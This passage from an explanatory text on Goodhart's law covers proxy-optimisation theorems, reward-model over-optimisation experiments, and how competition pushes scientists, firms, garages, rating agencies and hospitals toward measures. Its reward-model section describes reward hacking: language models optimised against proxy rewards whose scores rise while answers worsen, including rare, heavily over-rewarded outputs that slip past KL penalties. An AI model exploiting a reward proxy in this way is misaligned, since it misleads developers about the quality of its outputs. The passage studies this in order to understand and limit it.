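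Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two further cases. In the first, goal and error are normally distributed and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the measure. They call this *benign* because the expected goal doesn't fall, even though the correlation among the top scorers still weakens.

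Without that condition, their formula gives an average change in the goal of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each extra point on the measure. Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative when errors tend to be high where the goal is low. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the result is −0.25, so a change that scores four points higher on the measure lowers the goal by one point on average. Light tails therefore don't prevent optimisation from making things worse when errors are large and tend to be higher for worse options.

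In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors come with the lowest values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for this outcome, a narrower meaning than the earlier one. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, because an error of the same size then comes with an even lower value of the goal. Heavier tails are worse when the error is independent of the goal, but this example shows that the rule can reverse when the two are linked.

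El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to want whatever they have been watching. The measure predicted each candidate algorithm's results but underestimated this habit-forming effect. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the candidate with the highest measure scored 986. They don't offer this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, and the set-up is very simple, but it shows that the option with the highest measure can do terribly on the goal even when the two correlate well across all the options.

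### The reward-model experiments of 2022

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human judges. They worked with GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results.

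They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, they adjust the language model itself so that it tends to write answers that score well.

To describe how far optimisation had gone, they used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original model's. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. They wrote d for its square root and found that the average gold score, measured from the original model's average, closely followed the curve

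R = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at the start and β is how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

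| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Generating 1,000 answers instead of 147 takes nearly seven times as much computation and gives a slightly worse result. If β were half as large, the peak would move to d = 4 and be twice as high.

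The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it on n up to 60,000, so the later part of the curve was a prediction. Reinforcement learning needed a different formula, d(α − β log d), which peaks where log d = α/β − 1. This formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also produced a much larger KL divergence from the starting model for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

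Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

These curves are averages over many questions, and the pattern for a single question can differ. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model was therefore also an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't measure the gap between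 the labels and what people want.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, even though these methods have no separate reward model whose score could be exploited. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for quality. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

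Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the original. In the 2022 experiments, this had about the same effect as stopping early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail completely if the error in the reward has a heavy tail.

The heavy-tailed distribution from Alder's trials shows how. Suppose one answer in a billion gets a reward above 1,000, entirely through error. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15, less than that of picking the better of two answers. With higher rewards, the same gain takes even less divergence. Rewards above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, and a model that gives such answers once in 100,000 times also gains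 at least 10, for a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while the model stays almost identical to the original and is no more useful.

Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have such tails. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models and found distributions that looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search every possible text, so heavier tails may exist.

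This result makes the 2022 decline harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty lets the goal rise without limit, so the gold score should not have fallen. They attribute the decline to errors that weren't independent, because answers that exploited the proxy also tended to be worse. This explanation seems the most likely, and it fits the longer-is-better pattern that Gao and colleagues had described. Kwa and colleagues admit that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

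In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence*, which gives much more weight to large changes in the probability of rare answers. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 11.5 for the first model and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty grows as a model moves further into the tail. They prove that, for heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits the reward. In their experiments, penalising it kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did. The experiments used artificially heavy tails and deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary training.

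In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the method to each question. They estimate the tail of the reward scores from a sample of answers, then choose boldly if it is light and cautiously if it is heavy. They report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. Their rewards have an upper limit, and by "heavy" they mean that many answers score close to it. This differs from the rare, enormous errors in the other papers, so their results only loosely support the theorems.

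### When the turn comes

The theorems describe what happens as the proxy approaches its maximum or as selection becomes extreme, but not when the goal will start to fall. Neth points out that deriving this requires further assumptions about the path optimisation takes. Alder's path from (3, 3) turned after one step only because Alder used up its spare budget first. If it had cut accuracy from the start, it might have done harm immediately.

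*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the turning point in advance, because this would require a mathematical description of what people want. The paper argues for a limit on how hard anyone optimises such systems. It also calls the harmful case a plausible default. The theorems don't establish that much, since they cover particular distributions, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly had light tails. But the decline in 2022 probably happened with light tails too, so those tests are not very reassuring.

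Gao and colleagues forecast the curve well beyond their data, which suggests that the point where it turns down is predictable in a familiar setting. They could do this because the gold model scored every answer. A developer who wants to know what people think of the answers has to ask them, which is slow and expensive, and the proxy score keeps rising even after the answers have started to get worse.

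## How competition pushes people and firms towards the measure

A developer who suspects that a proxy has stopped tracking the goal can stop optimising it, but someone with rivals may not be able to. Competition can reward people for raising a measure (*incentive*), remove low scorers while others copy the high scorers (*selection*), or lead people to want a high number for its own sake (*internalisation*). Economists have mostly modelled incentives and tend to leave out selection, while researchers who study cultural evolution have done the reverse.

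### Incentive: a bonus also directs attention

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of the job can be measured. They begin with an argument over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the tests are reliable and teachers respond strongly to money, because a bonus makes people work harder but also shifts their attention towards the work it rewards.

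Suppose an employee at Alder divides effort between growth work, which brings in users, and accuracy work, which Alder can't measure. A unit of either is worth 1 to Alder. Without a bonus, the employee likes the job well enough to do 2 units of each. Changing growth work by x units and accuracy work by y costs the employee ½(x² + xy + y²) in extra effort. The xy term means that doing more of one kind of work makes the other more tiring. Alder then offers a bonus for each unit of growth work:

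| Bonus per unit | Growth work | Accuracy work | Total value minus extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

If growth were the employee's only task, Alder should pay the full value of 1 per unit. Here a bonus of 1 gains nothing over a fixed wage, and the best bonus is half that. For this example, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives a best bonus of

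(G − A/2) / (1 + ¾rσ²).

G and A are the values of a unit of growth work and accuracy work, σ² is the variance of the error in measuring growth, and r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk. The table assumes G = A = 1 and no measurement error. If accuracy were worth twice as much as growth, the best bonus would be zero. If it were worth three times as much, the best bonus would be −0.5, so Alder should pay the employee to do less growth work. Measurement error also lowers the best bonus, because it makes pay fluctuate for reasons the employee can't control, and Alder has to compensate the employee for that risk. If rσ² is 4, the best bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Pay should therefore depend less on a measure the noisier it is or the more important work it omits.

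In the most extreme case, the employee doesn't mind how a normal day's work is split between measured and unmeasured tasks, and the unmeasured part is so important that the rest is worthless without it. Any bonus is then a mistake, because it draws all the effort into the measured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and a date is easy to check. Homeowners also want care and good advice, which they can't measure. Commercial builders work to more standard specifications, and their contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time.

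This advice is for an employer who wants the unmeasured work done and is free to set the bonus. Alder can cut its employees' bonuses for growth, but it can't stop investors from rewarding a higher user count. Braganza argues more broadly that a firm that pays its staff for the wrong thing loses money and may fail, so competition limits how bad firms' internal measures can get. No similar pressure acts on a whole market or on academia, because nothing replaces them if they reward the wrong thing. Each firm in a market could pay its staff sensibly for raising user counts while the market rewards a poor proxy.

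### Selection: decline without cheating

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a scientific field in which nobody responds to incentives. Labs never cheat or change their own methods. A hundred labs test new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and journals accept only positive results. Each lab has an *effort* level from 1 to 100, which represents how careful its methods are.

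A lab with effort e starts a study in a given time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful labs work more slowly. In one set of runs, every lab detects a true effect 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability 0.8/(1 + 0.2e). These formulas give the following averages for 1,000 time steps:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings | False findings |
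|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 78 | 50 | 28 |
| 15 | 20% | 199 | 61 | 138 |
| 1 | 67% | 680 | 80 | 600 |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, all labs start with an effort of 75. After each time step, one of the older labs closes, and one of the labs with the most credit for publications founds a new lab that inherits its founder's methods with small random changes. Over a million steps, average effort falls sharply and most published findings become false, because careful labs leave fewer successors. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to how giraffes evolved longer necks without individual giraffes stretching theirs.

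The table shows that careless labs in the model also publish more true findings, because carelessness makes them faster without making them worse at detecting real effects. They do harm because readers can't tell which 80 of the 680 papers are right.

Smaldino and McElreath then had labs check one another's work. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had earned by publishing it. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. In a simpler version without evolution, frequent checking could make careful labs do better on average, but a few careless labs escaped a failed check by luck and had the highest scores. A field that hires mainly from its top labs can therefore still favour careless ones, even when careful labs do better on average.

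Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. They got the same results except in the runs where labs' tendency to replicate could evolve, which a coding error in the original model had distorted. With the error fixed, careless replications became so advantageous to labs that they briefly made up nearly all research, before careless new studies took over again. Effort still collapsed, and the original conclusions stand. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a published correction.

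Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, show that a field can avoid this decline if effort helps labs choose better hypotheses as well as test them carefully. In their model, the share of a lab's hypotheses that are true rises from 1% with minimal effort to 25% with very high effort. The field can then settle in either of two stable states, one careless and one careful. In the careful state, a lab that cuts its effort tests more false hypotheses, still rejects most of them, and so publishes less. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab the better hypotheses regardless of effort, the field declined as before. This suggests that selection can protect good work when the effort that serves the goal also raises the proxy. But this requires methods that can bring false positives down to about 8% or less, and a field that starts out careless enough will stay careless.

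Real data are consistent with the pessimistic model but don't prove it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of *statistical power*, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Power to detect small effects in the social and behavioural sciences averaged 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite repeated advice to use larger samples. Incentives alone could produce the same pattern. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* cites a model by Higginson and Munafò in which researchers most benefit their careers by pursuing new results with studies that have only 10% to 40% power. Smaldino and McElreath think the process in the pessimistic model and the effect of incentives probably both contribute.

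### Braganza's model: incentive and selection together

Braganza combines the two mechanisms in a simulation of 100 agents, who could be scientists or firms. Unlike the labs above, his agents can care about the goal. Each agent has a *practice angle*, θ, which describes how it works, and chooses an amount of effort, e. The *goal angle*, γ, describes how far the proxy points away from the goal. An agent then produces

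proxy value = e·cos θ

goal value = e·cos(γ − θ).

An agent with θ = 0° works purely for the proxy, and an agent with θ = γ works purely for the goal. If γ is 0°, proxy and goal coincide. If γ is 90°, working purely for the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. With γ = 120°, one unit of effort gives:

| Practice angle θ | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.87 |
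| 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Moving from 60° to 0° doubles the proxy value from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the goal value from 0.5 to −0.5. An agent who stays at 60° can also reach a proxy value of 1 by doubling its effort, which would raise its contribution to the goal to 1. But the burden of effort is e² divided by the agent's talent, so doubling effort makes the burden four times as large. With a better proxy, both changes from reorienting are smaller. If γ is 45°, moving from full goal orientation to full proxy orientation raises the proxy value from 0.71 to 1 and lowers the goal value from 1 to 0.71.

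Each round has two phases. In the first, agents adjust their effort. They get satisfaction from contributing to the goal, in proportion to a number g, and from scoring above a *survival threshold* on the proxy. Missing the threshold lowers their satisfaction more than twice as much as clearing it by the same margin raises it. The level of competition, c, is the share of agents below the threshold, so at c = 0.9 only the top 10% clear it.

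In the second phase, each agent below the threshold has about a 10% chance of being removed per round in the main runs. A randomly chosen agent from above the threshold then produces a successor to replace each one removed. The successor inherits that agent's practice angle, with a random change of around 2°, but its talent is drawn afresh. Practices can therefore drift over generations, but talent can't accumulate.

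Braganza reports that competition makes most individual agents work harder and tends to keep the talented ones, but also favours those whose practices serve the proxy. When competition is intense, goal-oriented agents, even talented ones, often see no hope of reaching the threshold and reduce their effort. Some of the losers contribute more to the goal than many of the winners.

Second, competition had an optimal level. With γ = 45° and agents who had no attachment to the goal, both proxy and goal values after 100 rounds were highest at a competition level of c ≈ 0.6. Agents had little reason to try when competition was weaker. When it was stronger, many gave up, average satisfaction fell and practices moved towards the proxy faster.

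Third, results on the goal are better when the proxy is more faithful (smaller γ) or agents care more about the goal (larger g). Judging success by the proxy can hide this. With γ = 90°, proxy scores were still highest at c ≈ 0.6, although results on the goal were best with much less competition. With γ above 90°, giving agents a stronger attachment to the goal could lower their proxy scores even as results on the goal improved.

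The fourth result is that after 10,000 rounds with g = 1, practices had moved well towards the proxy but still partly served the goal. The optimal level of competition had also fallen to about 0.2 by then. Practices ended up in a similar place at every level of competition, which mainly affected how fast they drifted. Where they ended up depended on the quality of the proxy and how much agents cared about the goal. The drift stopped because agents who contributed very little to the goal knew it and, on average, lacked the motivation to keep up. Braganza calls this outcome *lock-in* because the system stays as it is even though everyone values the goal and can see that the system serves it poorly.

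The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 aren't estimates for any real industry. When Braganza made satisfaction rise linearly with the proxy score and changed the selection rule, there was no longer an optimal level of competition, though more competition still sped up the drift and attachment to the goal still limited it. The result about where practices end up is therefore more robust than the result about an ideal amount of competition. When agents could choose their practices as well as their effort, the drift was almost immediate, but the final angle was about twice as large, so they kept more of the goal.

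In this model, contributing to the goal never helps an agent survive, except by motivating it to work. The model has no patients who leave a bad hospital or customers who notice a useless product. The proxy also stays the same, whereas Braganza points out that in reality the winners often decide what counts as winning. For example, successful scientists largely determine what good science is, and they may appoint people who work the way they do.

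### Internalisation: when the number becomes the aim

In Braganza's simulation, agents' attachment to the goal limits how far practices drift towards the proxy, and each agent's attachment is fixed. If people lost that attachment over time, practices would presumably drift further.

*Surrogation* is the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. A manager whose job is to keep customers happy may start to treat the survey score as customer happiness. In two experiments on how firms pay managers, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in Translation*) found that surrogation was strongest when pay depended on a single measure of the firm's strategy, and weaker when it depended on several. They explain it as a mental shortcut in which people replace a hard question, such as whether customers are happy, with an easier one about the score.

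Surrogation, or confusing a measure with what it is meant to measure, differs from chasing a bonus. A manager who knows that a survey is flawed but wants the money will stop chasing the score when the bonus ends, while one who has confused the score with the real goal may carry on. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, reports that people surrogate when a measure is merely present, even if no pay depends on it. In a brain-imaging experiment by Black, Kirwan and colleagues, people who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity surrogated less. This suggests that careful thought helps, but it doesn't show that telling busy managers to think harder would work.

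Involving people in decisions may also reduce surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and colleagues found less of it among people who had helped select the strategy behind the measures. Jeremiah Bentley's experiments, published in 2019, suggest how incentives could lead people to internalise a measure. Paying people on one measure led them to distort their decisions, and they then came to believe in it more strongly, possibly to justify what they had done.

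The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls *value capture*. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device then presents a simpler version of those values, usually a number, and the person comes to base decisions mainly on that version. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps, or enter a profession out of curiosity and end up caring about rankings.

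Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure means, and showing people the gap between the measure and what it stands for might correct it. Value capture needn't involve a mistake, because a person may know that steps aren't health and still want more steps. Nguyen objects that institutions design such numbers to be easy to compare across many people, so the numbers are unlikely to suit any one person's life. His account is philosophical and uses examples, and it doesn't establish how common value capture is. Some people also find that a simple number helps them do what they already wanted to do.

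Neither the surrogation studies nor Nguyen's account isolates the effect of competition. Competition plausibly pushes people towards the measure, because rivals usually attach more pay and attention to a shared number than one person working alone would. Braganza adds that competition can make serving the proxy feel like a duty. A lab leader who cuts corners may be protecting the jobs of a dozen colleagues she sees every day, while the harm to science is distant and uncertain. Many people would consider it more ethical to protect the colleagues.

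### The trap that nobody can leave alone

Suppose that the managers of Alder and Birch have internalised nothing. Both know that reminders don't help users, and both would prefer a market without them. Each firm has to choose between improving its accuracy and sending reminders, and earns the following annual profits in millions of dollars:

| | Birch improves accuracy | Birch sends reminders |
|---|---|---|
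| Alder improves accuracy | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 6, Birch 12 |
| Alder sends reminders | Alder 12, Birch 6 | Alder 8, Birch 8 |

If Birch improves its accuracy, Alder earns 12 million by sending reminders and 10 million by not sending them. If Birch sends reminders, Alder earns 8 million by sending them too and 6 million by not sending them. Alder earns 2 million more by sending reminders whatever Birch does, and Birch faces the same choice. Both firms therefore send reminders and earn 8 million each, when they could have earned 10 million each if neither had sent them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

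Alder's managers might care enough about their users to give up more than 2 million a year, and would then choose accuracy whatever Birch did. But selection can still favour reminders even if Alder's managers resist the incentive to send them. If investors close any firm that earns less than 7 million and Birch sends reminders, Alder earns 6 million and is closed, which leaves only the firm that sends reminders for others to copy.

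The blogger Scott Alexander made this kind of situation widely known in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", where he calls it a multipolar trap. Each party would prefer everyone to hold back, but any party that did so alone would fall behind, so they all give up whatever the competition doesn't reward. Afterwards their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off.

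One of his examples has 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including its own, $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his filter off then earns $999, while the others earn $699. If every farmer does this, they all earn nothing. Going back is hard because a single farmer who switched his filter on again would lose $299 a month.

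Alexander's essay argues by analogy and groups together cases that work in different ways. The farmers respond to incentives, while some of his other examples depend on selection. He also lists things that stop such races from destroying everything people value, including spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that competitors often have to give people something they want.

Smaldino and McElreath describe good science as a similar problem. Careful research benefits everyone, but the researchers who do it publish less. People often sustain cooperation by rewarding those who cooperate and punishing those who don't. Smaldino and McElreath doubt that this would be enough in science, because careful research produces knowledge, while jobs depend on publications. A group of careful labs may learn more than its rivals and still produce fewer successor labs. Changing the rules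 for a whole field would help, but this takes coordination, and those who change first often put themselves at a disadvantage.

The table for Alder and Birch describes a single choice, whereas real firms compete repeatedly. Suppose each firm improves its accuracy until the other sends reminders, then sends reminders itself forever after. A firm that sends reminders first gains 2 million once and loses 2 million in every later year. Holding back is worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. Firms find it harder to keep holding back when there are many rivals, when reminders are difficult to detect, or when they need money now to survive. The labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model can't hold back in this way because they never make choices.

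The result also depends on how users react. Suppose so many of them dislike reminders that the only firm sending them would earn 9 million instead of 12 million, with the other profits unchanged. If both firms are improving their accuracy, neither gains by switching to reminders. But if both are already sending reminders, a firm that stops alone still sees its profit fall from 8 million to 6 million, so users' dislike isn't strong enough to make either firm stop. Like the fields in Stewart and Plotkin's model, this market has a good stable state and a bad one.

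## When competition improves what people get and when it harms them

Braganza's model doesn't let patients leave a bad hospital or customers stop buying a useless product. People who trust markets would object that this omits the main thing that discourages firms from neglecting their customers. They would argue that a firm can raise a number for a while without serving anyone, but its customers will eventually notice and leave, and the number will fall.

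### The case for market correction

After its reminders, Alder had 12 million weekly users, 8 million of whom got something they valued. Birch had 10.2 million weekly users, 8.6 million of whom did. Suppose everyone who gets nothing of value notices this and leaves. Alder falls to 8 million users and Birch to 8.6 million, so Birch now leads on the count that had favored Alder. Investors can then compare the two by user count without knowing anything about accuracy, because users have already checked it and decided whether to stay.

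For competition to improve what people get, users must be able to tell whether the assistant helped them, at least after trying it. They must also buy or use it often enough for the firm to lose something by disappointing them. They need another product to switch to, which competition helps provide. A monopolist's unhappy customers can only put up with the product or go without. Finally, the price has to include all the costs, or a product can be good value for the buyer while harming everyone else.

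These conditions often hold well enough. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more rivals kept more goods in stock. A shopper who sees an empty shelf can drive to another shop.

The argument can fail in three ways. Buyers may be unable to judge quality, as when an assistant gives medical advice that its user can't check. The transaction may have an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside it and so is missing from the price. Or the buyer may not be the user, as when a company picks the software its staff must use.

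Volkswagen's emissions scandal involved both hidden quality and an externality. Its cars could detect when they were likely being tested in a laboratory and polluted more the rest of the time, and the extra pollution harmed people who had not bought one. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that researchers who compared carmakers found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

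### Emissions tests: giving customers what they want

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. It also fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. Most owners want their car to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test. Garages want to keep these owners as customers because repairs bring in far more money than tests. Bennett and colleagues found that owners were 11% less likely to return the following year if their car had failed.

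A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles. It compared pass rates, allowing for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so this means that roughly one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

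Garages might pass more cars in busy areas for innocent reasons, so the researchers also compared groups that should respond differently if cheating is the cause:

| Group | Change in pass rate per additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
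| Luxury cars | no significant change |

The test reads the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the stored fault codes, but this also resets several self-checks, which take a lot of driving to complete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars built before 2001 and one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. New garages needed customers most, and owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.

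These comparisons are strong evidence that competition for customers causes some of the leniency, although the researchers inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. The effect is small. Earlier studies of an older, more easily manipulated test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed were passed fraudulently. Competition probably adds to a problem that would exist without it.

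Bennett and colleagues also describe Snyder's 2010 study of liver-transplant centres. Centres facing more competition admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, to make them look sicker and move them up the waiting list. Because rival centres did the same, the effect on patients' health was negligible, much as Alder and Birch gain no advantage over each other when both send reminders.

### Credit ratings: the company being graded pays

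A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The companies that issue the debt pay for the ratings, and investors use them for free. Rating agencies once charged investors, but that model declined in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades.

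An agency still has a reason to be accurate, because nobody will pay for a rating that investors don't trust. But competition can weaken this reason. Suppose an agency makes a profit of $10 million a year while investors trust it. It could make another $5 million a year by inflating its ratings, with a 10% chance at the end of each year that investors find out and its profit stops for good. If the agency values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, staying honest is worth $100 million and inflating is worth about $79 million. Now suppose that new rivals reduce its normal profit to $4 million, while inflating would still add $5 million. Staying honest is then worth $40 million and inflating about $47 million, so the agency inflates its ratings.

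The incentive to inflate ratings also depends on how quickly investors find out. If they had a 50% chance of finding out each year, inflating ratings would be worth only about $16 million to the less profitable agency, and it would stay honest. Discovery tends to be slow for ratings because many bonds run for ten or twenty years. But some theories predict that competition makes agencies more honest, because an agency that damages its reputation loses little business if its customers have no other agency to use.

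In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this on American corporate debt from 1995 to 2006. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how the two older agencies responded.

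The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch's market share grew. An increase of 14 percentage points in that share, one standard deviation, went with an average rise of 0.19 steps on the rating scale, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced the estimate to about one in nine, with weaker statistical support. Ratings also predicted defaults less well. Companies rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated safe where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one. Accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had probably not become harder to foresee.

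Becker and Milbourn doubted that companies shopping around for the most generous agency explained the result, because the two older agencies rated nearly all corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding, having found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, so the result seems to depend on the method. Evidence on governments' credit ratings is mixed too. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, found that the older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another entrant, DBRS, did. The evidence that competition corrupts ratings is therefore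 weaker than the evidence from New York's garages.

Becker and Milbourn mention two similar markets where competition seems to have helped. Researchers found that competition had good effects among analysts who recommend shares. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and can check their short-term forecasts fairly soon. Another study found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's challenged the only existing agency.

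### One health service under two sets of rules

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice, with opposite results. In 1991 the government separated the local bodies that bought hospital care from the hospitals that provided it. Hospitals then competed for contracts with negotiable price and quality, but buyers had very little information about quality.

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals that faced different amounts of competition, using several measures based on the number of other hospitals within a 30-minute drive. It also used changes in policy, since ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and discouraged it after that. More competition went with shorter waiting times but more deaths among heart-attack patients. The trade publication Hospital Healthcare reported that the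 decline in quality more than cancelled a 7% gain from better technology. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut kinds of quality that nobody was measuring. Alder's employee similarly put less effort into accuracy when offered a bonus for growth.

The second attempt came in 2006. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared how outcomes changed at 160 hospitals, some in areas with many competing hospitals and others in areas with few. Improvements that reached every hospital, such as better drugs, should cancel out in this comparison. Before the reform, death rates were higher where hospitals had more competition, and afterwards they were lower. Patients in the more competitive areas also had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper and colleagues, 2011) used a similar design and found that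 heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

Carol Propper worked on both the 1990s study and the first of these later ones, so the opposite results are unlikely to come from researchers with opposite views. The rules had changed in several ways:

| | 1990s | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Negotiated | Fixed by the government for each procedure |
| Who chose the hospital | Mainly the local buyer | The patient, from at least five |
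| Information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, and from 2007 a website with death rates and infection rates |

Suppose the fixed price of an operation is £5,000 and a hospital can do it adequately for £4,000. The hospital can't attract patients by charging less, but it can spend up to £1,000 more per patient on better care without losing money. If the price were negotiable, it could offer the operation for £3,900 and make up the difference by cutting nursing that the buyer can't observe. Economists have long predicted that competition raises quality when the price is fixed above cost, but theory gives no clear prediction when prices are negotiable.

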